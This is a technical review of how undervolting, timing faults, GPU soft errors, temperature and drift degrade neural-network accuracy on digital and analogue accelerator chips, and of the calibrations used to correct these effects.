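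At 0.77 V_min, the network trained with bit errors still completed 88.4% of its flights, the same share as the ordinary network at the normal 1 volt. It used 3.43 times less energy for processing, and the drone flew 18.5% more missions per battery charge. The processor draws only 6.5% of the drone's power, so most of the gain in missions comes from a lighter heat sink, which lets the drone fly faster. Part of both improvements comes from removing the guardband, which requires no error tolerance. Compared with running at V_min, processing energy falls by a factor of 2.04 and missions per charge rise by 12%. Lowering the voltage further eventually wastes energy because the drone starts to take detours. At 0.73 V_min, it completed 10% fewer missions per charge than at 1 volt.

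Wan and colleagues also tested error patterns from two real chips. On one, the bad cells lined up in columns and turned 0s into 1s more often than the reverse. The network trained with bit errors succeeded in 86.0% of flights at an error rate of 0.067% and in 81.8% at 0.32%, about what the random-flip model predicts. This gives some support for modeling memory errors as random flips, although two chips are a small sample.

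### Late signals in arithmetic

Timing errors are harder to model because they depend on the numbers passing through the circuit. In *ThUnderVolt*, Zhang, Ghodsi and colleagues (2018) simulated the gates of a 256 × 256 systolic array modelled on Google's TPU, a processor for neural networks. Simulating the array as it processed one photograph took eight hours on a 40-core server, so for their photograph network they simulated 32 randomly chosen columns in detail and injected errors into the others at the rates they found in those 32.

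The accuracy of all four tested networks fell sharply below about 90% of the nominal voltage, where timing errors first appeared. In a network that reads handwritten digits, only one multiply-accumulate in 10,000 was wrong at 85% of the nominal voltage. Yet the typical error in one layer's outputs was 34 times the average correct output, because late signals often changed high-order bits.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a circuit that detects a late result and takes the next unit's clock cycle to finish it. The sum then omits the next unit's product, which does little harm because most weights are small. In simulation, the circuit cut energy use by 34% to 57% and reduced accuracy by at most 1%.

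*Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization* applies gate-level simulation to a 2-nanometre array at 0.5 volts. If the simulation leaves out manufacturing variation in the transistors' threshold voltages, nearly all the errors fall in the top 7 bits of the 24-bit total. With realistic worst-case variation, errors begin as low as the 12th bit. A simulation that treats all transistors as identical would therefore make many more bits look safe than would be safe on a real chip.

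The units in a systolic array all do similar work on every clock cycle, so a slow unit keeps producing errors. In the 2-nanometre study, timing errors from one unit out of 1,024 reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, to 0%, so protecting the average unit is not enough.

### A planner and a controller in Minecraft

The effect of errors is harder to measure in a robot than in a network that only assigns labels, because a robot makes thousands of decisions and can recover from some bad ones. Xie and colleagues studied this with JARVIS-1, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Its planner, a language model with 7.9 billion parameters, breaks a task such as making a stone pickaxe into subtasks. Its controller, a network with 61 million parameters, chooses each action based on what the game shows. The agent fails if it has not finished the task after 12,000 steps.

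Xie and colleagues designed a systolic array for a 22-nanometre process with a nominal voltage of 0.9 volts. They used software to turn the design into logic gates and calculated how often each bit of a sum would be wrong at each voltage. They gave every bit the same chance of flipping when they compared the planner with the controller, but used the calculated rate for each bit for the energy results. They ran each setting at least 100 times.

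They summarise both networks as robust up to a bit error rate of about 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. In their detailed results, however, the planner's success rate already plunges near 2 × 10⁻⁸. The controller's success rate drops noticeably only at around 10⁻⁴, an error rate 5,000 times higher.

The difference arises partly because the agent follows each plan for many steps, so one bad plan can cause many useless actions. The controller chooses again at every step and can often correct a mistake. Its mistakes also matter more at some moments than at others. Errors mostly sent the agent slightly off course while it was looking for trees, but while it was chopping one down, they could make it miss the block it had to hit and fail the task.

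The other reason is how language models process their activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. A few of these, called outliers, are much larger than the rest. The model also repeatedly normalises its activations, dividing them by their typical size. Unlike batch normalisation, this step calculates the typical size from the current activations, so one very large error affects all of them.

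Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations with a typical size of 1, and an error changes one of them to 1,000. Their root-mean-square size rises to about 32, so normalisation shrinks the other 999 to about 1/32 of their correct size. Outliers make such errors harder to detect, because the range of values treated as normal must be wide enough to include the outliers. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, an error changed the mean of the planner's activations from 5.36 to 9.93. In the controller, which lacks the planner's outliers, an error changed the spread only from 7.05 to 7.21. The parts of the planner that feed directly into normalisation were also much more fragile than the others.

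Xie and colleagues combined three remedies:

- A circuit replaces any result outside the normal range with zero.
- A fixed change to the planner's weights spreads the outliers over many activations without changing the planner's output.
- A small extra network predicts how critical the next steps are, and the chip lowers the controller's voltage when they are not critical.

At 0.75 volts, the unprotected agent almost never succeeded. Replacing abnormal results with zero brought its success rate back to an average of 71% of the error-free level across eight tasks, and also spreading the outliers raised this to 97%. With all three remedies, at the lowest voltages that preserved the success rate, computation used an average of 40.6% less energy than at 0.9 volts. The whole chip, including memory, used 29.5% to 37.3% less. These energy figures come from simulations of a chip layout.

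A hundred runs give only a rough idea of whether the success rate was preserved. At a true rate of 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so a fall from 90% to 85% would usually go undetected. In Xie and colleagues' check, the measured rate was 85.0% after 20 runs, 92.5% after 80 and 89.5% after 200. A hundred runs are enough to show that the planner is more fragile than the controller, but not to rule out a failure that happens once in a thousand tasks.

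The study also assumes that error-correcting codes keep the memory free of errors. This is reasonable if only the arithmetic runs at low voltage, but standard codes may not be enough if the memory also runs at low voltage.

### Whether bits fail independently

Xie and colleagues compared their simpler error model, in which every bit has the same chance of flipping, with one that uses the rate calculated for each bit. The two models gave similar curves on the one task tested. But both assume that each flip is independent of the others, so the comparison could not show whether that assumption is realistic.

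The assumption is still common. *DRIFT* (2026) studies diffusion models, which generate images, by flipping bits uniformly at random. *TreeFI* (2026), which aims to reduce the number of injections needed, assumes a single independent bit flip and explicitly leaves open whether that is realistic.

Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, provide evidence against it. They simulated the gates of a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) for more than three million simulator-hours. In each run, they held one point in the logic permanently at 0 or 1 while the processor ran one of 63 small test programs. They then compared the memory contents with those of a fault-free run.

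In the roughly 25,000 runs that produced wrong results with no error signal, 51% of the wrong values had become zero. Nearly all the others were ordinary-looking numbers with some bits flipped, and fewer than 40% of those had only one flipped bit. In reports on faulty CPUs, the share with only one flipped bit is 72% to 98%. The wrong values also tended to appear at regular intervals in memory, such as every 8th or 16th address, because the GPU's parallel calculations share circuits.

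Simulations that flip bits independently can therefore overstate or understate the risk. A few scattered zeros are often harmless, and the remedies of Zhang and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues depend on this. But faults in the GPU's control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of a processing block's output. A network that tolerates scattered errors may not tolerate the same number concentrated in one block.

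These percentages do not apply directly to undervolting, because Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects rather than late signals. They argue that most local faults, including delays, reach the output by the same paths and so produce similar error patterns. However, the high-order bits flipped least often in their GPU simulations but most often in the timing simulations of systolic arrays. An error model for low voltage therefore requires separate measurements of which bits fail together.

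The results also depend on where an engineer injects the error. *ENFOR-SA* (2026), which compares levels of simulation, notes that one flipped bit in a hardware register can cause several wrong bits in the output. Flipping one bit directly in the output does not reproduce this effect.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the registers of a real Nvidia A100 GPU while it ran six language models. A single flip caused a crash or changed the output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of doing so, the rate for eight flips would be almost exactly the same, at 86% (1 − 0.783⁸). This match does not show that real faults are independent, because Chai and colleagues chose the eight flips independently.

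Many of the failures were crashes, often because a flip had corrupted a memory address. Studies that change only weights and activations miss these crashes, though users can at least tell from a crash that something is wrong. Silent errors came mostly from flips in the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number. Flipping that bit changed the output without a crash or warning in up to 24% of runs, compared with less than 1% for low-order bits. In one case, the flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

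Chai and colleagues also found that normalisation layers were the least vulnerable part of the models. They measured how often an error in the output of a normalisation layer changed the final answer. In the Minecraft experiments, Xie and colleagues injected errors before normalisation, which then spread them to the other activations. The two results can therefore both be true, and together they suggest checking for abnormal values just before normalisation.

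### Voltage loss in an analogue array

Simulations of analogue chips that use Gaussian noise similarly assume that the error in each weight is independent of the rest. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Luquin, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well networks trained with such noise perform on a more realistic model of an array of phase-change cells.

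The wires in an array have resistance, so voltage drops along them and the cells receive less than they should. The drop depends on all the weights in a column and on which inputs are active, so the error is systematic but changes with the input.

Luquin and colleagues simulated a column of 512 cells in full circuit detail, then built a faster model that groups the cells into blocks of 64 and recalculates the current every nanosecond. Without read noise, the error was 2.54% of the normal spread of outputs in the full simulation and 2.51% in the fast model. With voltage loss as the only circuit flaw, the fast model's error was still 2.31%, so voltage loss was by far the most important circuit effect. Read noise in the cells, which they modelled from measurements, added an error of about the same size.

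Luquin and colleagues used the model to run two language models, BERT and ALBERT, on a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Both had been trained with Gaussian noise, which helped them tolerate read noise and rounding in the converters but was less effective against voltage loss. As they increased the wire resistance, up to ten times the realistic value, accuracy fell quickly towards 50%. ALBERT lost accuracy even when the voltage loss was modest.

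Two errors of about the same size can do very different amounts of harm, because random errors in a column partly cancel, while voltage loss reduces many of the column's products together. A designer who measures only the size of an array's error and tests the network with Gaussian noise of that size may wrongly conclude that the network is safe.

Luquin and colleagues repaired much of the harm from voltage loss with a simple calibration. They ran known inputs and calculated one scale factor and one offset for each column to correct the average loss. Both networks then tolerated much higher wire resistance. The correction cannot remove the part of the loss that varies from input to input, and the average may change if the inputs in use differ from those used for calibration.

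Luquin and colleagues did not use the realistic model in training because it made the network simulations about ten times slower. The model leaves out drift, and they programmed the cells days before measuring them so that drift would hardly affect the results. It also leaves out random telegraph noise, in which a cell's conductance jumps between levels, although they saw such jumps in some of the cells they measured. They omitted this noise because it matters only over much longer times than a single calculation, but a chip in use has to work over those longer times too.

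### Effects outside the error model

A simulation cannot reveal a failure whose cause is missing from its model. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) gives the example of a fault that corrupts a digital chip's program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. A simulation that only flips bits in weights and activations cannot reproduce this fault.

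Most of this work leaves out temperature. Wan, Zhang, Xie, Luquin and their colleagues varied voltage, wire resistance or noise instead. For a digital chip, an engineer with a measured curve of errors against temperature could convert error rates into temperatures, just as with voltages. The conversion is harder for an analogue chip, because heat changes the overall gain, the ratios between weights and the differences between cells, each by a different amount. A single error rate or noise level cannot represent all three, so an engineer has to heat a real chip and measure them.

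## Temperature tests on analogue chips

Engineers test how temperature affects a real analogue chip by running a temperature sweep. They write the weights or calibrate the chip at one temperature, then heat or cool it in steps without changing the settings. At each step they run multiplications whose exact results they know, to measure how far the arithmetic has shifted. They often also run a full set of test images or sounds to see how many more answers the network gets wrong.

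The equipment ranges from a heat gun to a climatic chamber, a closed box with controlled air temperature. Heat can also disturb the instruments around the chip, and a change in their voltages could be mistaken for an effect of temperature on the chip. *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems* (2025) tests analogue circuits that imitate nerve cells. The experimenters used a thermal camera to check that the temperature had settled, and monitored the source of the chip's bias voltages to make sure that it stayed constant. The two neurons shown in the paper fired faster as they warmed, along similar curves. The hot output was essentially a speeded-up version of the cold one, the spiking equivalent of a change of gain.

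### How engineers measure the error

Once engineers know a chip's gain, they can express the remaining error as a share of the signal. Summ and colleagues, who tested the BrainScaleS-2 chip, use two such ratios:

- The error-to-signal ratio is the size of the whole error, systematic and random together, divided by the size of the signal.
- The noise-to-signal ratio counts only the random part of the error.

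Suppose the exact result is 100 and a hot chip has a gain of 0.8, so it should give 80. If it gives 90, the error is 10 and the error-to-signal ratio is 12.5%. If repeated runs scatter by 3.6, the noise-to-signal ratio is 4.5%, so most of the error is systematic. The noise-to-signal ratio can rise even when the noise falls. If the same chip had a gain of 1 and a scatter of 4 when cool, its ratio was 4%. Heating then reduced the noise by 10% but the signal by 20%, which raised the ratio to 4.5%.

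The other common measure is the effective number of bits. An ideal digital converter with n bits makes small rounding errors, and for a standard test signal the ratio of signal to error is 6.02n + 1.76 decibels. Engineers measure this ratio on the real chip and solve for n:

effective number of bits = (signal-to-error ratio in decibels − 1.76) / 6.02.

Rizzo and colleagues, who built the flash-type chip at the University of Pisa, measured outputs with a typical size of 648.2 millivolts and a typical error of 10.21 millivolts. The ratio of output to error is 63.5, or 36.1 decibels, which gives 5.7 bits of precision. Doubling the error reduces the precision by one bit.

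Both groups remove the gain before calculating these figures for a heated chip. The error-to-signal ratio or number of bits can therefore stay good even if all the chip's outputs double, so a full test report also needs to give the gain.

### BrainScaleS-2 from 40 to 90 °C

Summ and colleagues heated one BrainScaleS-2 chip from about 40 to 90 °C in six minutes with a heat gun and let it cool back over ten minutes. They took a measurement every ten seconds, nearly 100 in all, and read the temperature from a sensor on the circuit board. The chip multiplied random inputs and weights that covered its full range. Each neuron did a different calculation, because giving them all the same one could have caused unusual interference between them.

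At 40 °C, noise was the larger error in most neurons, but in a few the systematic error was much larger. As the chip warmed, the systematic error shifted, and the shift varied between neurons in size and direction. Most errors moved away from zero, but one neuron's large error at 40 °C partly shrank. Adding the same constant to every output would therefore reduce the error in some neurons and increase it in others.

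The gain fell as the temperature rose, the opposite of what happens in an array of subthreshold memory cells. The noise also fell, but more slowly than the signal, so the noise-to-signal ratio rose slightly. The error-to-signal ratio rose much more. Summ and colleagues conclude that systematic error causes most of the loss of quality at high temperatures, assuming that the two kinds of error are additive. Their noise figure is probably too high, so noise may account for even less of the loss.

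They then ran a speech network on the chip to recognise ten classes from the Google Speech Commands recordings, each converted into a 64 × 40 grid of sound intensities. The network has three layers, with 128, 128 and 10 neurons. The first layer takes 2,560 signed inputs, but the chip can only handle 128 at a time, so this layer needs 20 runs. Their combined noise has a standard deviation of 5.4 converter steps, compared with 1.5 and 1.7 in the other two layers. The network has no biases because the chip doesn't support them, so a change in gain alone should do little harm. The neurons' separate errors are the more likely cause of wrong answers.

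Summ and colleagues compared four ways of training this network:

- Noise-free training imitates the chip's coarse numbers and its gain in software, without random errors.
- Standard noisy training adds random errors whose typical size matches the noise expected in each layer.
- Variance-aware noisy training draws a new noise strength for every training example, so the network learns under both quieter and noisier conditions.
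- Hardware-in-the-loop training takes a network from standard noisy training and trains it on the real chip for another 80 passes through the data.

They also calibrated the chip at 40, 60 and 80 °C and tested the networks with each calibration. They plot the accuracies against temperature, and the curves show which methods are more accurate more clearly than they show by how much.

The networks trained only in software did best near the calibration temperature, where the error-to-signal ratio was also lowest. Networks trained with either kind of noisy training were far more robust than those trained without noise. Varying the noise strength during training gave a further, modest gain away from the calibration temperature. The gain was probably modest because varying the strength prepares a network for changes in the amount of noise, whereas heat mainly changed the systematic errors.

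Hardware-in-the-loop training generally gave the best networks, but the temperature at which they did best depended on how training was combined with calibration. All of this training was done at 40 °C because training on a hot chip would have taken too long. When the chip was calibrated at 60 or 80 °C, it had uncorrected errors at 40 °C, and the network learned to compensate for them. Training therefore helped accuracy at the cool end of the range, while calibration helped at the hot end. Neither helped above the calibration temperature, where accuracy fell quickly.

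Calibrating near the top of the expected temperature range was therefore the best choice. With the 80 °C calibration, accuracy held up well over the whole range, and Summ and colleagues single out the network trained with the 60 °C calibration as remarkably robust. That result may be partly due to chance, because they compared many combinations on one chip and this was the best of them. The general pattern is more convincing, since it follows from the temperatures at which the network was trained and the chip calibrated.

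The systematic errors also changed predictably with temperature. Summ and colleagues propose building this change into the training, which would require measuring every chip.

### The Pisa chip from 10 to 60 °C

Rizzo and colleagues tested a much smaller network, with two layers of eight neurons. It classifies handwritten digits from 1 to 8, reduced to 4 × 4 pixels. They wrote the weights at 30 °C with a read voltage of 1.15 volts, the voltage that drives the memory cells during a calculation. Then they ran 8,000 test images at each of six temperatures, 10 °C apart.

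At 60 °C, errors in the weights could exceed 75%. The larger signals pushed the amplifiers towards the limit set by the supply voltage, which distorted the highest outputs. At 10 °C the outputs shrank, so the noise mattered more.

Rizzo and colleagues correct for temperature changes by lowering the read voltage by 3 millivolts for every degree above 30 °C and raising it by the same amount for every degree below. Lowering the voltage shrinks the weights and changes the ratios between large and small weights in the opposite direction to heat. The adjustment therefore corrects the gain and part of the distortion, but it cannot correct differences in how individual cells respond.

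| Temperature | Accuracy at a fixed 1.15 V | Corrected read voltage | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 77.7% | 1.21 V | 81.6% |
| 30 °C | 83.1% | 1.15 V | 83.1% |
| 60 °C | 70.9% | 1.06 V | 83.0% |

The same network scores 85% in software with exact arithmetic. According to the abstract, the corrected chip stays within 2% of the software network over the whole temperature range, but at 10 °C the gap is 3.4 percentage points. Even so, at 60 °C the correction recovers nearly all of the 12 points that the chip would otherwise lose to heat.

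The chip's errors would affect some users more than others, which the overall accuracies do not show. Rizzo and colleagues also provide confusion matrices, tables that count how often the chip mistook each digit for another. At 10 °C and a fixed voltage, the chip classified 319 images of a 2 as a 3. This is 4% of the whole test set, but almost a third of all the 2s if the eight digits were about equally common. For a user who only needed to recognise 2s, the chip would be less accurate than its 77.7% average suggests.

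The chip made different mistakes in the heat. At 60 °C it classified 299 images of a 5 as an 8 and 220 images of a 4 as a 7. These two confusions made up about 22% of all its errors, and the rest were spread over all the digits. A test in the cold would therefore not have shown which digits the chip was most likely to confuse in the heat. The voltage correction greatly reduced all of these typical mistakes.

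At a fixed voltage, accuracy fell by 12.2 points between 30 and 60 °C, so at least 12.2% of the answers must have flipped. With the correction, accuracy was almost the same at both temperatures, but the flip rate is unknown.

### A flash chip that needed no correction

Guo, Merrikh-Bayat and colleagues, in *180-nm NOR-Flash Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Image Classifier*, report a very different result from similar hardware. Their chip also stores weights as trapped charge, runs its cells below threshold and is made in a 180-nanometre process. It correctly classifies 94.7% of black-and-white images of digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. They took no special steps to protect it against temperature changes, yet when they heated one chip, its accuracy rose slightly.

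Guo and colleagues suggest three partial explanations, which they did not test separately. First, they had trained the network to make the gap between the correct output and the runner-up as large as possible. Second, the circuit works with differences between paired signals. Third, heat shifts all the cells in the same direction, so much of the change cancels in those differences.

The task probably matters too. A 784-pixel image contains much more information about a digit than a 16-pixel one, so fewer images should be classified by a narrow margin. The Pisa network misclassifies about one image in six even at its best temperature, which suggests that many of its correct answers have narrow margins. According to circuit theory, such answers change first when the errors grow.

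The Pisa chip needed a temperature correction and the other chip did not, so a test of one chip is not enough to judge whether subthreshold flash in general needs one.

### One correction factor per array of phase-change cells

Heat affects glassy and crystalline material differently, so a single correction factor cannot fix every weight in a phase-change array. In practice, such a correction is adequate only if the remaining errors are small enough for the network to tolerate.

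IBM researchers measured how 10,000 phase-change cells respond to temperature and time, and built a model that reproduces the measurements. They then ran experiments on more than 1.1 million phase-change weights with three kinds of network: a multilayer perceptron (a plain stack of fully connected layers), a convolutional network (the usual type for images) and a recurrent network (which handles sequences). Applying a single scaling factor to all the outputs of each array corrected the average shift from both temperature and drift over time, and prevented any significant loss of accuracy in all three networks.

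An earlier IBM study, *Temperature Compensation Schemes for In-Memory Computing using Phase-Change Memory* (Giannopoulos, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2020), helps explain why this can work. It gives the activation energy of the glassy material as 0.2 electronvolts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.015 between cells. With these values, warming from 30 to 60 °C multiplies the conductance of the glassy part by 2.0 in an average cell, and by 1.9 or 2.1 in cells one standard deviation from the average. A correction factor that removes the average doubling therefore leaves an error of only about 5% in a typical glassy cell. Cells that are mostly crystalline are still overcorrected, but many networks tolerate errors of a few per cent in their weights.

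A chip can obtain the correction factor by measuring a column of reference cells and comparing the result with the value at the original temperature. This also accounts for ageing but requires an extra measurement. Alternatively, the chip can look up the factor in a stored table, which requires only a temperature sensor but assumes that the cells still behave as they did when the engineers made the table.

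Giannopoulos and colleagues aimed for multiplication as precise as that of an 8-bit digital circuit, a stricter goal than correct classification. They considered ordinary phase-change cells too variable for this, so they used projected cells, which have a conducting layer beside the glass. The layer's conductance changes by only about 0.3% per °C, and by nearly the same percentage in every cell.

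In a simulation of a 256 × 256 array, two correction formulas reduced the error. The simpler one allows for the conducting layer alone and cut the error by a factor of 20 to 30. The other also allows for the small current through the glass and cut the error by a further factor of 10 to 15.

The researchers programmed cells to represent a 4 × 3 table of weights and ran 5,000 multiplications while the temperature rose and fell between 25 and 55 °C. Both formulas reached roughly 8-bit precision. The more detailed one was only marginally better, because electronic noise, which neither formula covers, hid nearly all of the predicted improvement. A few results were also wrong because heat had sped up the gradual relaxation of the glass. The test was easier than computing on a real chip in one respect, since the researchers measured each cell separately and added the currents numerically, while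 a real chip would add them on a shared wire.

Zurla, Vignali and colleagues built an array of four million cells (*A 28-nm FD-SOI CMOS Analog-IMC Core Based on PCM*, 2026). Its multiplication error stays below 2.14% from −40 to +125 °C, a much wider temperature range than in any of the network tests above. But this figure covers only the arithmetic, and how many of a network's answers change because of such an error depends on the network's margins.

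### A speech circuit at 0, 27 and 70 °C

Some analogue chips store their weights as bits in ordinary digital memory, so the weights don't change with temperature. But the calculation is still analogue. Each memory cell draws a small current from a shared wire, and that current changes with temperature. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A 33.6-136.2 TOPS/W Nonlinear Analog Computing-In-Memory Macro*, describe a circuit of this kind for a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes sequences such as speech. The network sorts recordings into 12 classes of spoken keyword.

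The circuit's main protection against heat is called replica bias. At the end of a calculation, the converter measures the voltage on the wire by comparing it with a series of reference steps. The cells that create these steps are identical to the ones that do the multiplying. If heat increases the current in every cell by 20%, the signal and the steps both grow by 20%, so the converter still counts the same number of steps.

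A second safeguard keeps the ratio between large and small weights stable as the temperature changes. The circuit represents them with two groups of cells at slightly different supply voltages. The voltage difference must grow with absolute temperature to keep the ratio right, so a small generator adjusts it. In simulation, a ratio that should be 2 stayed between 1.99 and 2.02 from 0 to 70 °C.

The temperature results all come from circuit simulation. Yang and colleagues found that converter error was largest at 70 °C. They then added random errors with the distribution found at 70 °C to the network in software, and accuracy fell from 91.2% to 90.1%.

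The researchers also made five chips and measured their accuracy, though not at different temperatures. Accuracy was up to 1.4 points lower than their software model predicted. They attribute most of the gap to the model drawing errors from one fixed distribution, whereas the real errors depend on the input. The estimate for 70 °C uses the same simplification, so the actual loss at that temperature could be noticeably larger than the estimated 1.1 points. Only a measurement on a heated chip would show how large it is.

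*A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) reports simulations of another 65-nanometre circuit with replica bias. The spread of the converter's errors was 31% larger at 70 °C than at 27 °C. An image network trained to tolerate noise lost less than 0.55% of its accuracy at 70 °C, compared with 0.4% at 27 °C. The results from the two designs support the principle of replica bias, but neither was measured on a hot chip.

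### Device, correction and task

Heating lowers accuracy by 0 to 12 points on real flash chips, and by more in simulations based on measured memory cells. The losses differ partly because heat affects each kind of cell differently. In a subthreshold cell, heat acts mainly by lowering the threshold voltage. In the flash memory studied in *Dynamic pass bias control for temperature-resilient neural networks* (Park, Im and colleagues, 2025), the current rises mainly because heat helps charges cross the boundaries between grains of silicon. In a projected phase-change cell, the layer that carries the current hardly responds to heat.

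Temperature correction often affects accuracy more than the device does. At 60 °C, the Pisa chip is among the worst performers with a fixed read voltage and among the best with a corrected one, even though the cells and weights are the same. An accuracy reported "from 10 to 60 °C" therefore describes the chip together with its correction circuit and temperature sensor, and holds only if all three work.

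The correction that best restores the weights may not give the most accurate answers. Park and colleagues measured commercial memory at 25, 55 and 85 °C, then simulated an image network with the measured changes. To correct for temperature, they adjusted a bias voltage on the cells that were not being read. With this voltage set to 5.0 volts at 85 °C, the weights at 25 °C and 85 °C matched best when the 25 °C setting was 5.4 to 5.5 volts, but accuracy was highest when it was 5.9 volts. They think the converter and other circuits after the memory cause the difference. The adjustment recovered about 10.5 percentage points of the accuracy lost at 85 °C, but not all of it.

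Harder tasks leave more of a network's answers close to a decision boundary. *Temperature-Resilient RRAM-Based In-Memory Computing for DNN Inference* (2022) used measurements of resistive memory at up to 120 °C to simulate two image tasks. A new training scheme recovered more than 30 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, and more than 60 points on TinyImageNet, which has 200. The unprotected networks must have lost at least that much. With the same memory, accuracy therefore fell roughly twice as far on the harder task, so a chip that passes a test on handwritten digits may still fail on images from a car's camera.

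### Changes in voltage, and chips that compute with light

Measured voltage sweeps on analogue chips are less common than temperature sweeps. Rizzo and colleagues made one while looking for a temperature correction, varying the read voltage from 1.06 to 1.21 volts at each temperature. Raising the voltage affected the weights much as raising the temperature did. A chip that corrects for heat by adjusting a voltage therefore needs that voltage to be very steady. Under their rule of 3 millivolts per °C, an unwanted change of 30 millivolts, or 2.6% of the read voltage, should shift the weights about as much as a 10 °C change in temperature.

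*IMAGINE* (2024) describes a 22-nanometre chip that adds up electric charges instead of currents. Lowering one of its supply voltages from 0.4 to 0.28 volts gradually made the outputs less proportional to the exact results. Raising the supply voltage shortened the chip's timing pulses and increased the voltage lost along its wires, so the typical error grew slightly. A higher voltage normally gives a digital chip more safety margin, but it can make an analogue chip's results worse.

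Photonic chips, which multiply and add with light, are even more sensitive to temperature. Some store weights in microrings, tiny loops that let through more or less light depending on how closely its wavelength matches the ring. Heat shifts the matching wavelength. *Control-free and efficient integrated photonic neural networks via hardware-aware training and pruning* (2024) reports running such a chip for several hours without temperature control. The matching wavelength drifted by around 12 picometres, less than a hundred-thousandth of the wavelength of the light. This gave the weights an average error of −0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so most of the error was a shift that the weights shared.

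The usual solution is to hold the temperature constant. *Single chip photonic deep neural network with accelerated training* (2022) reports keeping the chip at 31 °C to within 0.004 °C, using an electric cooler and a feedback system. The results apply to a chip with that equipment. Without it, the chip would be exposed to ordinary changes in room temperature, which are hundreds of times larger than the changes during the test.

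### Few chips and even heating

Most of these sweeps cover very few chips. Summ and colleagues used one, and Guo and colleagues compared the accuracy of three but heated only one. Even if three chips all pass a temperature test, the failure rate among chips from the same factory could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Small samples are a bigger problem for analogue chips than for digital ones, because heat shifts the neurons and cells differently in each analogue chip.

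A heat gun or climatic chamber also warms the whole chip, whereas in normal use a busy processor next to an analogue array may heat one side more than the other. This could cause errors in a larger design laid out like the Pisa chip's first layer, which keeps positive weights in the left half of the array and negative weights in the right half, then subtracts one total from the other. With the threshold figures used earlier, subthreshold current grows by about 2.7% per °C. Suppose a neuron's positive products add up to 100 and its negative ones to 90, giving a correct result of 10. If the left half is 5 °C warmer than the right, the positive total grows to 114 and the result becomes 24. A single read voltage for the whole array cannot correct this error, and a temperature sweep that heats the chip evenly would not reveal it.

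A test at only the two ends of a temperature range can miss the worst conditions, which may lie in between. Lombardo, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Cryogenic In-Memory Computing with Phase-Change Memory*, measured individual cells from 5 to 400 kelvin (−268 to +127 °C) and used the results to simulate multiplications over a year. The error was larger at 100 and 200 kelvin than at room temperature, but near 5 kelvin it was about as small as at room temperature.

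Heat can also leave a lasting change. Above about 350 K (77 °C), Lombardo and colleagues saw some partly glassy cells slowly crystallise, which raises their conductance. Cooling does not restore the glass, so the chip's weights stay wrong until someone rewrites them. A temperature sweep can detect this only if it ends with a second test at the starting temperature.

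## Tests of stored weights over hours, days and months

In a temperature sweep, most of the effect disappears when the chip returns to its starting temperature. A retention test instead holds the temperature steady and lets the stored weights change over time. Engineers write the weights once, test the network soon afterwards, and test it again after hours, days or weeks without rewriting them. They usually lengthen the intervals between tests, because most analogue memories change fastest just after a write. The weights keep changing while the power is off, so time in storage before a chip is first used also counts towards their age.

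### A phase-change network over one day

Joshi and colleagues wrote ResNet-32, their 32-layer image network for CIFAR-10, to a prototype phase-change chip. Each of the network's 361,722 weights used two cells, for a total of 723,444. The equipment wrote each value in up to 55 rounds of pulsing and checking. This worked for 99.1% of the cells that needed a nonzero value, and the researchers did not exclude defective cells.

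About 25 seconds after its weights were written, the network classified 93.75% of the images correctly, compared with 93.87% in software. Without drift correction, its accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing, within about 1,000 seconds (17 minutes).

Joshi and colleagues first corrected the average loss with the usual rescaling of outputs, which they call global drift compensation. From time to time, when no images are waiting, the chip applies a fixed voltage to every row of an array, adds up the currents from some of the columns and divides the sum by the sum measured soon after the weights were written. With the chip's average drift exponent of 0.06, this ratio is about 0.61 after a day, so the chip multiplies its outputs by 1.63. The procedure measures the loss directly, so it needs no clock or drift formula. It kept accuracy above 92.6% for the whole day.

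Under the drift equation, the fraction of conductance lost since the last calibration depends only on the ratio of the chip's current age to its age at that calibration, both counted from when the weights were written. The uncorrected network failed when its age had grown 40-fold, from 25 to 1,000 seconds. A chip last calibrated at one day old would lose the same fraction of its conductance by day 40. Calibration therefore needs to be most frequent just after a write and can become less frequent as the weights age.

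Accuracy still declined slowly with global drift compensation, because cells drift at different rates. Noise in the cells also made accuracy fluctuate from one reading to the next. Joshi and colleagues reduced both problems by updating the constants in batch normalisation, the step that subtracts a signal's average and divides by its spread. The chip runs a set of calibration images, measures the new average and spread in each column, and uses them in place of the values from training. The weights and the network's other learned constants stay the same.

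For example, suppose a column's sums had an average of 20 and a spread of 10 during training, but after drift and rescaling they have an average of 17 and a spread of 9. With the old constants, an average sum becomes (17 − 20)/10 = −0.3 instead of 0, and the new constants bring it back to 0. Each column gets its own correction, whereas global drift compensation uses one factor for the whole array. Correcting each column kept accuracy above 93.5% for a day, a gain of 0.9 percentage points.

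The better correction needs more memory. It used 2,600 training images, which take up about 8 megabytes uncompressed, or about 22 times as much as the network's weights would need at 8 bits each. The images must also resemble those the network will see in use, or the new averages will be wrong.

The equipment read each cell separately, and a computer, not the chip, used those values to do the network's multiplying and adding. The result includes real drift, noise and defective cells, but not the voltage lost along shared wires. For longer periods, Joshi and colleagues used a statistical model of the cells that had matched the one-day measurements. It predicts that updating the constants adds 1.8 points of accuracy after a year on CIFAR-10. For a larger network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the predicted gain is 7 points.

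### Error growth on the 64-core chip

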